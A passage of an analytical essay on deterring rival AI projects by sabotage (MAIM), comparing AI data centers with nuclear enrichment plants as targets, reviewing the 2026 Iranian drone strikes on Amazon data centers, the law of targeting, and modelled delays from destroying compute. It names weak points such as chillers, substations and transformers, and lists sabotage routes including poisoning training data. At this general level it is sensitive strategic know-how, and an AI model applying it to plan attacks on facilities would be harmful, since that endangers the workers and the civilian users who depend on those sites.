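Critics also doubted that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks. They are probably right about the preparations, but a leader still has to approve the attack. In 2007 George W. Bush had high-confidence intelligence that Syria was building a reactor, and he refused to bomb it.

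### Would they see it in time?

Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, objected that governments cannot observe one another's AI projects well and that a sudden jump in capability could surprise them. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, similarly wrote in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that enrichment plants leave radiological traces, whereas the compute, electricity and experts that an AI project needs exist at dozens of sites.

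David Abecassis of MIRI, who also worked on the treaty drafts, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, which they consider plenty of time. The Syrian case suggests months could leave little time to act. Israel bombed the reactor about five months after showing the White House its photographs, and by then American agencies had been following the North Korean connection for six years.

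A rival also has to know what to look for, and several critics complained that MAIM had no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja name the recursion as one, and they argue that deterrence can survive some vagueness. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying the threshold, and nobody has tested it by bringing down the American power grid.

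A blackout is a single event that everyone notices, but AI systems can take over research gradually, with people checking less and less of the work. Two governments could therefore disagree for months about whether a recursion had begun. Iran's uranium enrichment also rose gradually, from under 5 percent to 20 and then 60, but inspectors could at least measure the level.

### Could they sabotage it?

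This premise is MAIM's strongest. Hendrycks and colleagues list many ways to attack a project, such as bribing or blackmailing employees, poisoning training data, and attacking cooling systems. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which helps to hide an attack. They estimate that building a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and it still would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues do not show how long any of these attacks would delay a determined developer.

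Hiding an attack also makes it less useful as a threat. Stuxnet's designers wanted Iran's engineers to blame their own work when centrifuges broke. An AI developer who mistakes sabotage for a bug will fix the bug and carry on, without learning how determined the attacker is.

Wildeford and Delaney similarly argued that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution that nuclear deterrence depends on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because a state would disable a project before it could do harm, and developers can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it. The second point is true of developers who already believe sabotage is likely. To convince the others, a state would have to attack openly at some point, which carries a greater risk of escalation than covert sabotage.

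### Would the threat deter anyone?

The political scientists Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, writing for the research institute RAND, argued that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged. The state loses the project either way, so it might as well try to complete it.

A simple calculation supports this objection. Suppose a government thinks its project has a 20 percent chance of escaping sabotage. Success would be worth V, and being sabotaged would leave the government worse off by L than stopping voluntarily. Racing is worthwhile if 0.2 × V is greater than 0.8 × L, or when V is more than four times L. If an attacker destroys only the project, L is roughly the money spent on it. MAIM's first premise is that V is enormous, since superintelligence might bring mastery over every rival. The more a government believes this, the harder it is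 to deter by threatening only its data centers. Threatening other assets, at the top of the escalation ladder, would raise L but also bring states much closer to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM is useful even against a state that races regardless. The state would have to spend money on protection, it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is reasonable, but slowing a rival down and learning about it fall short of deterring it. They also say that no state would in practice race at all costs against such a response, but they offer no evidence beyond the severity of the response.

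Rehman and his co-authors also warned that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, because a state can panic and attack without following a doctrine. But they also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, which would make a mistaken attack easier to justify. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist, even though many governments objected.

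### The precedents behind MAIM

The first four precedents below come from Hendrycks and colleagues and the last from Hendrycks and Khoja.

| Precedent | What it is meant to show | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bertrand Russell's proposal of preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union | Fear of a rising rival makes extreme measures thinkable | Russell was a philosopher, and no American president ordered such an attack |
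| American plans against China's nuclear program in the early 1960s | The same | The United States held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Stuxnet | States can secretly sabotage a rival's project | It probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges, while Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing |
| The 1972 treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles | Rivals can agree to stay vulnerable | It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew |
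| The American campaign against Iran's nuclear program | States do attack threatening projects in advance | Iran has no known bomb, but inspectors have lost track of its uranium |

In the first two cases, people considered preventive attacks on a great power but held back, whereas MAIM is based on the assumption that states "will act". China was much weaker in the early 1960s than it is now and did not yet have nuclear weapons.

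The missile treaty is a misleading comparison. It kept each side's cities exposed, but the superpowers protected the weapons they would retaliate with, hiding many in submarines. Strategists worried that if an enemy could destroy those weapons in a first strike, both sides would be tempted to shoot first. Under MAIM, the AI projects that rivals fear would themselves be exposed to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the parallel with MAD was only meant to help explain the idea and that their argument rests on features peculiar to AI. That is a fair defense, but it means the long nuclear peace lends MAIM little support.

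Iran is the closer parallel in method, but it kept enriching uranium despite many years of threats by Israeli leaders to bomb its nuclear plants. Attackers carried out the threat in 2025 and again in 2026, so the case is better evidence that states will attack than that the threat of attack deters. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### When sabotage would pay

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. In the simplest version, each country either cooperates or sabotages the other. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage no matter what the other does, so both choose sabotage.

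In a simple example with invented payoffs, two countries get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. A country therefore gains one point by sabotaging, whatever its rival does.

Cooperation can survive if the countries meet repeatedly. A country that cheats gains one point now, but if the other side then stops cooperating for good, it loses two points in every later round. Cheating therefore has no net benefit for a country that values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But leaders may expect AGI to settle the contest, leaving no later rounds to consider. RAND's model adds such decisive "wonder weapons", as well as repeated play and preemptive strikes.

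The result also depends on sabotage bringing little retaliation. If an attacker expects to lose two points to retaliation, attacking a cooperative rival yields 2 instead of 4, and cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. All four countries in the nine cases compared earlier lacked nuclear weapons. China and the United States have them, so a missile strike would probably bring that retaliation, while secret sabotage might not. An attack is therefore more likely if leaders expect the rival's success to be decisive, believe a strike would win substantial time, and think they can avoid retaliation. They could be wrong about any of these, and the Iraq war shows how badly a government can misjudge a rival.

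### What the CNAS report recommended

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama White House. The report makes nine recommendations. One is to hold a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. Others are to open diplomatic channels with China about AI and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

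RAND was already running a series of scenario exercises on AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one set, in which participants worked through an invented crisis with a simulated national security adviser. Another RAND report describes the exercises as simulated meetings of the committee of senior officials that prepares a government response.

News reports made the recommendation sound like a plan. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (OECD, 2026), an automatically generated entry in a database of AI incidents, called it a proposal in its headline. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* did much the same, but also quoted Stokes calling missiles and bombs "the most dangerous" option. Wilkins's headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), is more accurate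 because it includes the word "consider". But Wilkins also writes that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, when Stokes declines to judge whether it will emerge and asks what would follow if it did.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compared such talk to terrorism and warned that ideas from CNAS could become official policy. The comparison is exaggerated, but China has some reason for concern. The recommendation is about when and how to intervene, which partly assumes that the United States would. Stokes also discusses strikes as a real option, including before China has AGI, and said in September that American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify such measures.

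According to Wilkins, Stokes writes that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. This analysis applies to whichever country is behind. American developers were ahead in 2026, so China was the laggard with a motive to attack.

The report itself contains good reasons for caution. CNAS describes AGI as a rising priority in Beijing but not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and says it might never become one. A country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military power, which might not work. Its arrival might also be gradual and impossible to observe. An attacker would then have to judge whether a program existed and how close it was to succeeding, as American analysts had to with Iraq in 2002.

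### Resilience and restraint

RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as AGI gets closer. Two strategies from 2026 are meant to make that race less dangerous without threats to sabotage the other side.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's progress in AI. Mueller was an early critic of MAIM. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defenses against new AI-enabled weapons. The name comes from nuclear strategy, where a country whose forces can "ride out" a first strike can still retaliate, so it doesn't need to strike first. Similarly, a country that could survive falling behind in AI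 would have less reason to bomb the leading country.

Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, which asks states not to fortify their AI projects in case rivals take it as preparation for dominance. That concern is reasonable, since Iran's tunnels under mountains made its intentions look worse and led the United States to use its largest conventional bombs. But resilience can also mean spare transformers, better computer security and defenses for the power grid, none of which looks much like a bid for dominance. The bigger weakness of resilience is that it addresses only one of the two dangers in MAIM's first premise. A country that could withstand a rival's new weapons would not necessarily be safe from an AI that the rival had lost control of, which is the danger that worries Yudkowsky.

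In February 2026 researchers at GovAI, a British research institute, and IAPS proposed another approach, credible restraint. Making restraint credible is difficult. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Limits that outsiders can check would be more convincing than promises. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether it complies, without revealing its secrets.

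The 2015 agreement with Iran is the best nuclear precedent for restraint of this kind, because inspectors could confirm that Iran was complying. It began to collapse when a new American president withdrew the United States from it. An AI agreement would face the same risk, and a developer could resume training much faster than Iran could reinstall its stored centrifuges.

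## Data centers compared with enrichment plants as targets

Proposals to stop AI projects by force assume that frontier AI depends on large data centers, which an attacker can find and damage. A data center is easier to hit than a centrifuge hall inside a mountain, but hitting it delays the project only if the work cannot continue elsewhere. The enrichment plant may be the better target by that measure.

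### Fordow and Abilene

Iran designed the Fordow enrichment plant for about 3,000 centrifuges. If each one takes up 1.5 square metres, including aisles and pipes, they need about 4,500 square metres, less than a football pitch. If each uses 300 watts, they draw about 0.9 megawatts (MW) in total. Both per-centrifuge figures are rough assumptions, but the plant would be tiny compared with an AI campus even if the real figures were several times higher.

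Stargate Abilene in Texas, where Oracle operates AI chips for OpenAI, is a suitable campus for comparison. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that it has the computing capacity of about a million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the power capacity of its computers as 824 MW. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 MW. Epoch bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80 percent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its pages give both 946 and 1,246 MW for a third site, Colossus 2 in Memphis.

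| Property | Fordow | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | Roughly 4,500 m² for the centrifuges | About 360,000 m² in eight buildings, on a site of 3.5 km² |
| Power | Roughly 1 MW for the centrifuges | 824 MW for the computers, and about 1,000 MW or more with cooling |
| Visible from orbit | Tunnel entrances, roads and ventilation shafts | Buildings, cooling equipment, generators and substations |
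| Protection | An estimated 80 to 90 metres of mountain | Ordinary roofs and walls, with fences and guards |
| Comparable sites | One other main plant in Iran, at Natanz | Dozens, mostly in the United States |
| Fragile parts | Spinning rotors and their power supply | Transformers, cooling, network equipment and chips |
| Time to replace | Months for a few cascades, years for a whole plant | Untested; some smaller Amazon sites were still out of service after seven months |
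| What survives elsewhere | Enriched uranium, spare centrifuges and most staff | Copies of weights and code, other data centers and most staff |
| Danger to people nearby | A leak of toxic gas | Fire, and the loss of online services further away |
| Owner and users | A state agency with few civilian customers | Private companies with mostly civilian customers |

Satellites can find both kinds of site but show much more of a data center. In images of New Carlisle, Epoch's analysts could count the roofed buildings and see crews installing generators and cooling equipment beside them, whereas everything important at Fordow is inside the mountain. But satellite images don't show what a data center's chips are doing. Epoch points out that companies can divide a data center among many jobs, so an attacker might destroy a building full of chips that were processing customers' queries while the training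 run continued next door.

Epoch's list covers 99 AI data centers with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, and the five largest account for a little over a quarter of that. By contrast, the United States could hit most of Iran's known enrichment capacity by bombing Natanz and Fordow. Epoch's list is also incomplete because sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and their combined capacity may be large.

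An attacker can shut down a data center without destroying its chips. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline. That depends on the design. New Carlisle, for example, cools its computers directly with outside air and has no external chillers. Power equipment is a more general weakness. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, estimates that the older Colossus 1 site in Memphis gets 300 MW from the grid through two substations and about 200 MW from gas turbines. Losing both substations would therefore cut its supply by about 60 percent, not counting what its batteries could briefly provide.

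The easiest parts of an AI data center to hit, such as its transformers, are worth less than the chips and servers, which make up most of its cost. A site that loses only its transformers can restart once replacements arrive. At Fordow, by contrast, a power failure can wreck the centrifuges themselves, as probably happened at Natanz in April 2021.

Neither site poses the radiation danger of a working reactor, whose fuel contains highly radioactive material. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas in an enrichment plant's centrifuges, is mainly a chemical hazard. When it leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride, which burns the lungs. A data center contains diesel fuel and batteries that can burn, but an attack would pose little danger to the surrounding area and would mainly endanger the people inside. Oracle (2025) counted more than 6,400 workers building the Abilene campus.

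### Why a training site is so much larger

A bomb requires a small, fixed amount of material, which the IAEA puts at 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Centrifuges use little electricity because their rotors spin in a vacuum with almost no friction. A state that already has uranium enriched to 60 percent could finish enriching it for a bomb with one cascade of about 170 newer centrifuges, which would fit in about 255 square metres, roughly the area of a tennis court.

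Training a frontier model takes a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. Power use at Abilene is about 2,300 watts per square metre of building, compared with about 200 at Fordow. Removing 1,000 MW of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius would require pumping about 24 cubic metres a second, compared with 24 litres a second for a 1 MW centrifuge hall. A buried AI campus would still have to release its heat through large equipment at the surface, which satellites could detect and missiles could hit.

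The chips also have to work closely together. During training, each group of chips handles part of the calculation, and the groups combine their results before the next step. Long or slow connections leave expensive chips idle. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but it is simpler to keep most of the chips on one campus. That campus then needs a power plant's worth of electricity, from the grid, its own turbines or, as at Abilene, both.

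Competition is another reason for the size. A 30-year-old bomb design would still work, so a state can make do with a small, slow plant, but an AI developer has to keep up with its rivals to stay at the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued and a developer spent three extra years building underground, a site designed to match today's record would open when the record was about 35 times higher. The doubling may well slow down, but the calculation explains why companies in a hurry build ordinary halls on flat land.

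Data centers can still be built underground, and operators in the United States, Europe and China already run some in disused mines, bunkers and caves. A government that cared more about the facility's survival than its cost could bury a large one, or a smaller one that used better algorithms. But a campus on the scale of Abilene would be much harder to hide and protect than an enrichment plant like Fordow.

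### When the work can move

If bombs destroy a state's only enrichment plant, the state cannot add to its surviving stock of enriched uranium until it builds another plant. Its engineers may still know how to enrich uranium, but they need working centrifuges to do it.

A data center's computers produce files. If a training site burns down, a developer that has stored a recent copy of them elsewhere can load it onto other chips and resume training, losing only the work done since that copy. But the developer still needs enough chips. It might divert chips that serve its customers, rent others, or continue more slowly at a smaller site.

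Suppose a developer has 1,000 MW at its main training site and uses another 1,500 MW elsewhere to serve customers. If it lost the main site, it could resume training at full speed by diverting two-thirds of the remaining capacity from customers. It would lose a lot of revenue, but the model would not be delayed much. If it kept serving all its customers, training would stop. The delay therefore depends on how much capacity the developer is willing to take from customers, and on whether a government orders other companies to help.

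Spare computing capacity is now scarce. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Justin Copie, head of a company that works with Amazon, as saying that people don't realise how scarce it is. When a displaced training run is moved to other chips, it usually displaces some other work, so compute is still lost overall.

Enrichment can also be moved between sites, though less easily than computing. A state with several plants, as Iran had at Natanz and Fordow, can shift work from one to another. But it cannot rent idle centrifuges abroad or send enriched uranium over a network, as an AI project can with chips and model weights.

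### The March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states, and on 1 March its drones hit data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

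Amazon groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three "availability zones". A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over. According to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the zones in a region are within 100 kilometers of one another. The backup zones protect customers against a fire or a power cut, but the whole region is within range of the same attack.

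Amazon at first reported only that "objects" had struck its infrastructure. It later confirmed that drones had directly hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that another had landed near one in Bahrain. Two of the three UAE zones went offline, followed by one in Bahrain, which The Stack dates to Monday, 2 March. Water used to put out the fires caused some of the damage.

Customers in the UAE lost access to rented servers, file storage and databases. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, two payment firms and several large banks, including Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, reported disruptions. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully restored, according to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*.

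The same Czech article describes an internal Amazon document obtained by Business Insider. In the worst-hit building, the document listed 14 racks of rented servers as out of service and five more as affected, along with serious structural damage, flooding and a cooling failure. It recorded an indirect hit and a small fire at a second building, although Amazon had said publicly that drones directly struck two buildings. If the rack count was nearly complete, the drones destroyed few computers, and most of the harm came from damage to the building and its cooling.

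Amazon repeatedly lengthened its estimate of the repair time. In an early notice, it estimated several hours. In the next, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, it estimated at least a day. By 3 March Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, and on 30 April it said the UAE region would need several months. That week its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Some customers' programs were running normally, but Amazon had suspended billing and was urging all customers to leave the region.

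Meanwhile Iran attacked again. Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region on 24 March, and in April Amazon lost a second zone there, which took the whole region offline. *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026) reports that an attack also damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai about a month after the first strikes.

On 15 September Amazon announced that part of the loss was permanent:

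| Location | March and April | 15 September |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, zone 1 | Not among the zones first reported offline | Affected, with recovery work continuing |
| UAE, zone 2 | Offline from March | Amazon cannot restore data held only there |
| UAE, zone 3 | Offline from March | Affected, with recovery work continuing |
| Bahrain, whole region | One zone lost in March and a second in April | Amazon cannot restore data held only there |

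Amazon said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand". It promised news on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027. Markovic (2026) notes in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that most customers had already moved. In late October, Amazon still had not restored service in Bahrain or parts of the UAE.

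### From cloud sites to AI training sites

The strikes confirm that a few drones can put a commercial data center out of service for more than half a year, but the same buildings might have reopened much sooner after a single raid in peacetime. Amazon's crews were working in a war zone that Iran kept attacking, and the closed Strait of Hormuz made it harder to bring in heavy equipment. Amazon may also have seen little point in rebuilding quickly within range of the next attack.

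Customers kept working because they had copies elsewhere and Amazon had spare capacity. They also had time to move. Amazon advised them to do so after the first zone in Bahrain failed, and most did in the weeks before the second failed. If an attacker had hit every zone on the first day, more customers would have lost data.

There is no public evidence that anyone was training a frontier model at the damaged sites. Ordinary cloud work is split into many separate jobs, most of them small enough to fit into spare capacity in Europe or Asia, but a frontier training run is a single job that may need hundreds of thousands of chips at once. Its files would be easier to save than the records of a thousand companies, because one developer controls them and can copy them every day, but the run itself would be harder to relocate. Vogt and Kollars put the power of an ordinary server rack at 5 to 15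 kilowatts and that of an AI rack at over 100, so AI sites depend even more heavily on their cooling.

The argument for striking AI projects relies on two claims, that data centers are fragile and that hitting them would delay a model. Iran's attack therefore supports only the first claim. Testing the second would require a case in which the attacker hit an active training site and the developer tried to continue elsewhere.

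The strikes also did not stop companies from building in the Gulf. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that construction on more than $100 billion of large AI projects has generally continued, even though insurance costs have risen sharply. New commitments are less certain. A consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had grown more cautious. The Wall Street Journal found in September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its share of a huge planned campus in Abu Dhabi, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

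### Air defense, dispersal and burial

That campus, with a planned capacity of 5 GW, is now the main test of how to protect AI data centers. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened its first phase, Stargate UAE, and included a map of its supposed location. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a September Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, relies on six unnamed people. They said the UAE was considering air defenses, putting some facilities underground, and spreading the later phases across the country instead of building everything on 26 square kilometers. The most sensitive data might be stored inside mountains. The government had not settled on a plan, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said only that work was progressing and that it continuously reviewed the details.

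Air defense would have to be very good to protect such large sites. If it shoots down 90 percent of incoming drones and an attacker sends 20, the chance that at least one gets through is about 88 percent. One drone will not destroy a campus of several square kilometers, but it may hit a substation. Jamming, anti-drone nets, and blast-resistant concrete are cheaper, but they would do little against the heavy missiles and bombs that the United States or China could use.

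Dispersal forces an attacker to hit more places. If 5 GW were divided equally among 25 sites, each would have 200 MW, and losing one would remove 4 percent of the total. But the operator would have to guard 25 sites instead of one, connect them all to power, and accept slower links between the chips. Slower links matter little for serving customers but could matter a great deal for training, so a country that spreads out its data centers may protect its online services better than its frontier projects.

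Burial protects the computers best, but it is expensive and leaves power lines and cooling equipment outside. An operator can reduce that weakness with spare equipment. Winter-Levy told EnterpriseAM that there are many ways to harden a data center but that they are expensive, and the extra cost offsets part of the Gulf's main attraction, cheap power.

Some companies are trying secrecy as well. An Oracle executive told The National that the company is reluctant to say where all its new Gulf sites are (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026). He also described a "digital embassy", which lets a government move its data and services to another country in an emergency while keeping them under its own legal control. This probably protects data better than concrete does, but it doesn't protect the chips.

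The Emirati plans also weaken MAIM's case against fortifying AI projects. The UAE is considering tunnels because Iran sent drones, so a buried data center is now weaker evidence of a bid for dominance than it would have been before March 2026.

### When a commercial data center is a military objective

Under international law, an attack on a data center must meet two separate requirements. The state must have the right to use force at all, and the distinction between preventive and preemptive attacks bears on this requirement. Once there is an armed conflict, the particular building must also be a lawful target, which it can be even if the attacker had no right to start the war.

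The usual rule for targets comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely treat this rule as binding on every state. A building can still be a military objective if it is privately owned and most of its customers are civilians.

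Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. Amazon declined to comment. The claim is plausible, since the US military rents computing from Amazon and, according to several news organisations, used Anthropic's model Claude on Amazon's systems during the attacks on Iran. But nobody has shown publicly that any of this work ran in Bahrain or the UAE. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that the more sensitive government work stays inside the United States, though contractors' data might have been affected.

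In late March the Guards also published a list of 18 companies, including American technology firms and G42, as potential targets. A list of companies does not meet the legal test, because the attacker has to judge each site by its own contribution to military action. The United States is in a weaker position to object because it interprets this test broadly. Its military accepts attacks on objects that sustain an enemy's war effort economically, which is how it justified bombing the Islamic State's oil trade. Under that interpretation, a data center that earns a country at war a lot of money might qualify as a target even if no soldier uses it. Many lawyers outside the United States reject this interpretation.

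If the site qualifies as a military target, the attacker must still weigh the military gain against the expected harm to civilians and call off the attack if the harm would be excessive. Deaths and injuries at the site clearly count, but lawyers disagree about indirect effects. A day without a banking app probably counts for little, whereas patients could die if a hospital loses their records.

An enrichment plant raises some of the same problems, since it can enrich uranium for power stations as well as for bombs. The protocol gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, but not to enrichment plants or data centers.

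A frontier training site fits the rule badly. A model contributes nothing to military action during training, so an attacker would have to rely on the site's "purpose", meaning its intended future use. That is easier to argue if the developer has a military contract than if the attacker only fears what a very capable model could do. The attacker must also expect a definite advantage from the strike. If the developer has copies of the model and enough chips elsewhere to continue, destroying a building worth tens of billions of dollars may gain the attacker very little.

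## How long destroying AI hardware would delay a project

A developer that loses one data center can continue on chips elsewhere, so an attacker who wants a long delay has to destroy much of a country's compute. Even that would not stop deliveries of new chips, and AI companies install more each year than the year before.

### How quickly new chips replace lost ones

Suppose a country's installed compute grows by a factor g each year, and a strike destroys a share f of it in one day. Without the strike, compute after t years would be g^t times the starting amount. With it, the country has g^t − f, because it lost a fixed quantity of chips and still receives everything it ordered. The lag is the number of years by which compute trails its old path:

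lag = −ln(1 − f/g^t) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's latest growth figures are a little lower. Quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, and *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the past year. The table gives the delay in years from a strike that destroys 90 percent of the hardware.

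| Time after the strike | Lag if g = 3 | Lag if g = 2.5 | Delay to a project due at that time, if g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| One year | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Two years | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The last column gives the counterfactual delay, ln(1 + f/g^t) / ln(g), which starts much lower than the lag. A country left with a tenth of its compute is back where it stood two and a half years earlier, but it regains the lost level in about eight months because deliveries are now far larger than they were then. The immediate lag is therefore a poor guide to how late the project will finish.

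The formula assumes that buyers keep paying, that buildings and power are ready for new chips, and that the strike misses chips in transit. The last assumption matters because not all the chips sold are running. Epoch estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. A strike that destroyed 90 percent of the running chips would have destroyed only 72 percent of those sold.

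Slower growth would help the attacker. Epoch sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, though the evidence is not statistically significant. If g fell to 2, the lag after one year would be 0.9 years. The attacker could also keep bombing. If it destroyed 90 percent of every later delivery too, compute would stay at a tenth of its old path and the lag would stay at 2.5 years for as long as the bombing lasted, but the project would still finish.

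### A simulation of strikes on the United States and China

A simulation from 2026 applies the same reasoning in more detail. It starts with the effective compute needed to train a given AI system, such as a superintelligence or a system that outperforms human AI researchers. Effective compute is the amount of physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The simulation combines a forecast of global chip supply, estimates of how much compute each country has and how it is distributed, and a model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It then changes the supply of compute to represent a strike and calculates how much longer it would take to reach the target than without the strike.

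The assumed Chinese share of the world's compute is about 14 percent, falling to 9 percent by the time of the strike as the United States closes off imports and smuggling. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to reach a similar estimate independently, finding that since 2022 about 10 percent of AI compute has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States.

The simulation has three levels of attack:

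| Level | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either 50 to 90 percent of installed compute, or the chip supply chain | Very little delay from hitting data centers; nearly ten times as much at best from hitting the supply chain, but only early on |
| Medium | Both at once | A peak delay not much longer than from the supply chain alone, but strikes stay effective until later |
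| Maximal | Both, and then 90 percent of new compute every month | The longest delay |

Overall, the author estimates that destroying AI hardware would delay a project by roughly one to five years. In the scenarios where the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was never more than three years.

The percentages destroyed are inputs to the simulation, so it cannot show whether an air force could achieve them. The author expects that doing so would require hitting several dozen targets, some with several buildings. The author considers a successful Chinese attack on the United States almost infeasible, because China has less ability to strike at long range and would face more targets.

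Epoch's figures for each country's share of compute suggest that China would gain little even if its strike succeeded. Destroying 90 percent of American compute would leave the United States with about 7 percent of the pre-strike world total, compared with China's 10 percent. But if the United States kept receiving 72 percent of new chips, and supply grew 2.5 times a year, it would be ahead again in less than three weeks. Installing the chips would take longer than that, so China's lead might last some months.

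### Giving the surviving chips to one project

After a strike, a government could take the remaining chips from other users and give them to its leading developer. In the simulation, one project receives 90 percent of the surviving compute and of everything built later, and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium strike. After a minimal strike on the supply chain alone, the project can have more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

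That result follows from how little of the world's compute any one developer uses. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, and that the five frontier developers with the most compute together used less than half. The rest ran smaller companies' models, recommendation systems, image generators and much else.

On a rough estimate, if the United States lost 90 percent of its compute and gave nine-tenths of the remainder to one project, that project would have about 6.5 percent of the pre-strike world total. In the simulation, the leading developer normally spends 37 percent of its compute on serving customers. If OpenAI spent the same share, its research used between 6 and 9 percent of the world total before the strike. The project would therefore lose at most about a third of its research compute. If the attack destroyed only half of the country's compute, the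 project would have at least three times as much research compute as before.

Such a seizure would be easier because a government would need to give orders to only a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Using the seized chips together would be harder, since they are different makes and are spread across many sites. The seizure would also shut down services that other businesses rely on.

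The reserve is also shrinking as a share of the world's compute. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of that compute between them and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. Within five years they would hold about 80 percent. By then, a government that seized everyone else's chips would gain much less for the leading project, and an attack on that project would do more damage.

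A government may also concentrate its compute without being attacked. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will do so to let at least one Chinese developer nearly match the American ones. If a government would have concentrated its compute without a strike, it has no reserve at other developers to draw on afterwards, and the strike causes a longer delay. Estimates for the Osirak raid are similarly uncertain because they depend on what Iraq would have done without it.

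### Chip factories as targets

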